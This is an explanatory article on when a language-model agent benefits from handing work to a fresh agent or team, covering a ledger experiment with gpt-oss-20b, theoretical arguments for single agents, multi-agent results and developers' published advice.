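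The case for handing off gets stronger as the job gets longer. With 100 transactions, a single agent's chance of success falls to about 0.002%, while twenty agents with five transactions each still have a 16% chance. With a ledger of five transactions, there is no reason to hand off.

These figures are illustrative, because Anchan and Sen chose plausible costs instead of measuring them. Whatever the costs, a fresh start is worthwhile if the errors it avoids through a shorter context outweigh the errors the summary causes. If a model were equally accurate at every context length, a fresh start would avoid no errors, and one agent would always do at least as well as several.

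The same rule applies to compaction. An agent that continues from its own summary has the same disadvantages as a new agent given that summary, so each round of compaction adds those of another handoff.

### What the ledger experiment tested

Anchan and Sen also tested the idea on artificial ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to keep a running balance of program-generated transactions, each padded with administrative notes to about 400 tokens. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number, for instance to reverse a payment made three to twelve steps before, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

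Anchan and Sen first measured how often a single agent made a mistake in a step. The rate was 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in the context and 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the harm from a handoff, they ran twelve transactions on each of another 100 ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The agent working from a 300-token note made fewer mistakes than the one continuing the conversation (2.0% against 5.2%), because its context was much shorter. After adjusting for the difference in context length, they estimated the harm from the handoff itself at 0.036.

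They used these two measurements to calculate how often a single agent and a chain of five-step agents should succeed, then compared the calculated rates with runs on 100 ledgers of each length. A run counted as a success if the agents got every relevant step right and passed on the balance unchanged in every note.

| Transactions | One agent: calculated | One agent: observed | Five-step agents: calculated | Five-step agents: observed |
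|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain did better at all three lengths, and the formula came within nine percentage points each time. The chain also got the final balance right more often (64% against 49% on the shortest ledgers).

The experiment did not test when it is better not to hand over. According to the formula, a single agent should do better on ledgers with fewer than about 10 transactions (uncertainty range 6 to 27), but the shortest ledger tested had 20. Nobody has yet shown this advantage. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so the calculated rates are not forecasts.

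The loss from the handoff is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are consistent with no loss or with one far larger than in the illustrative ledger.

The notes were unusually easy to write because each sender knew exactly what the receiver would need. Anchan and Sen told senders to write down the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, and no reversal went back more than twelve transactions. In Liu's worlds with hidden rules, senders left out clues because they did not know what mattered, and handoffs there would probably do much more harm.

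The single agent was also at a disadvantage because it was a small model, set to reason only briefly, and had to keep every padded transaction in its context. If a builder had given it a short program to do the arithmetic, it might not have needed any handoffs.

### The case for a single agent

Tran and Kiela argue for using one agent. According to Anchan and Sen, their argument starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. If a single agent and a team have the same limit on reasoning tokens, the single agent should do at least as well because it sees everything. Tran and Kiela tested this with three families of models on questions that require combining several facts, and found that single agents matched or beat teams.

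Ao and colleagues prove a more general result. Their dominance theorem shows that a team can't do better than one ideal decision-maker who has all the team's information, unless the team brings in new information from outside. The ideal decision-maker could always work out what each member would have written and make the same decision, and may also find a better one.

Real models aren't ideal decision-makers. The theorem assumes that the single agent can process any amount of information, and Tran and Kiela's argument assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that the agent uses a fact as well in a long context as in a short one. When they damaged the context by hiding or replacing parts of it, the team outperformed the single agent once the damage was heavy. That test did not vary the length of the context, so it doesn't show how long a job has to be before a real agent needs help.

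The theorem is still useful to a builder because it narrows down what a team can offer. Splitting up the work can help if the model handles long contexts badly or if the agents bring in new information, for example by running a test, though a single agent with the same tools could run that test too. Giving several agents the same text and different job titles neither shortens the context nor adds information.

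### When several agents do better

Splitting a job among agents succeeds most clearly when its parts hardly depend on each other. Jwalapuram and colleagues, in work that Anchan and Sen summarise, gave models long tables of prices with several investors' transactions mixed in. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and its most common answer was used. When an expert split the job so that separate agents handled each investor, the score rose to 96.5, while the cost rose only from $478 to $555.

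Six systems that automatically organise agents gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at about two to five times the cost. The expert's division of labour barely helped GPT-4o, an older model, whose score rose from 22.1 to 22.6. Giving a model a short context doesn't help much if it can't do the step.

Handoffs can also work when every step depends on the last, if they lose no information. Meyerson and colleagues had agents solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, that takes over a million moves. Each agent made one move, several agents voted on it, and the next agent received the exact position of every disc. The run had no errors. With a million handoffs, even a one-in-a-million chance of loss at each would leave only a 37% chance of success, so a prose summary would not have been good enough. Few jobs have a state that can be described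 so exactly in a message.

Tang and colleagues prove that a team's advantage grows with the number of steps, but in their team several agents try every step independently, and a selector picks out a correct answer if there is one. Suppose each attempt at a step is right 95% of the time. One attempt per step gives a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps, while two independent attempts and a perfect selector give 95%. But the team uses twice as much computing power, and copies of one model often make the same mistake. The proof also doesn't include any downside to handoffs, so it is of little use for deciding when to hand work over.

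Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team on different tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could examine separate questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by up to 70%. Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict when more agents help. Anchan and Sen report that it explained 37% of the variation on new data, so it isn't reliable enough to use without a trial run.

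### What developers advise

Most published advice is to start with one agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, from the time of Claude Opus 4.5 or later, describes engineering teams that spent months on elaborate designs and then got equally good results by improving a single agent's instructions. OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents also recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent first. In the same year, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". In Yan's example, two subagents build parts of a simple game. Neither can see the other's decisions, so one produces a background in the wrong style and the other a bird that doesn't match it.

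Anthropic reports that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for the same task. The extra tokens go to reading some of the same material, sending each other messages and writing summaries. In Anchan and Sen's longest ledgers, by contrast, the single agent read 2 million tokens and the chain 0.2 million, because the single agent reprocessed its whole history at every step. The agents in the chain each read only their own part and never discussed anything. The number of extra tokens therefore depends on how much the agents have to share.

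Anthropic says using several agents is worthwhile in three situations: when irrelevant material would fill up the main agent's context, when parts of the job can run at the same time, and when the work needs specialised tools or instructions. In the first situation, for example, a customer service agent can have a subagent look up an order and get back 50 to 100 tokens instead of more than 2,000.

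The same guide recommends dividing work by the context it requires rather than by type of activity. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons behind the code. When Anthropic assigned planning, coding, testing and reviewing to separate agents, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Yet Anthropic's later system for building a game maker also had a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The guide makes an exception for checking, since a reviewer can test a finished program without the coder's context. A separate planner is harder to reconcile with the advice, but that planner handed over a full written specification before any coding began, so there was little unwritten context to lose.

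This advice comes from companies that have seen many systems, but they publish few of the measurements behind it. Anthropic also expects the limits to shift as models improve.

### Where the comparison with fatigue fails

Choosing when an agent with a full context should hand off is like choosing when a tired doctor's shift should end, in that carrying on and handing over both have drawbacks. However, those drawbacks have different causes for agents than for doctors.

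Agents don't get tired from being awake as doctors do, so limiting their working hours would make little sense. An agent that waits a week for an answer is no worse afterwards if its context hasn't changed, while one that opens a few enormous files can fill its context in minutes. Limiting context is more sensible, but length alone is also a poor guide. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before some arithmetic problems. Arithmetic errors rose only from 5.5% of answers without the extra text to 6.0% with the most. But the model left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time, up from zero, apparently because that instruction was so far back. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this without a handoff.

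A doctor can also sleep and return to the same patient, often with restored attention and still remembering most of the case. Clearing an agent's context removes both the burden of a long context and what the agent knows about the task, unless the software saves a record. However, software can delete an old file listing from the context and leave everything else in place, which nobody can do for a tired doctor.

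A rested doctor who takes over may also bring different experience, but a fresh copy of an agent has the same training as the one it replaces. Replacing an agent that has a short context and is working well therefore gains little.

For these reasons, the shift-length trials don't show when an agent should hand off. A builder can measure this directly by saving the agent's state, then running the next few steps both in the old context and from a note, as Anchan and Sen did. The measurement has to include the kind of work the agent will do, and the builder should repeat it with each new model. A model that copes better with long contexts can work for longer before a handoff helps, so a rule of five steps per agent that suits gpt-oss-20b could worsen a stronger model's results.
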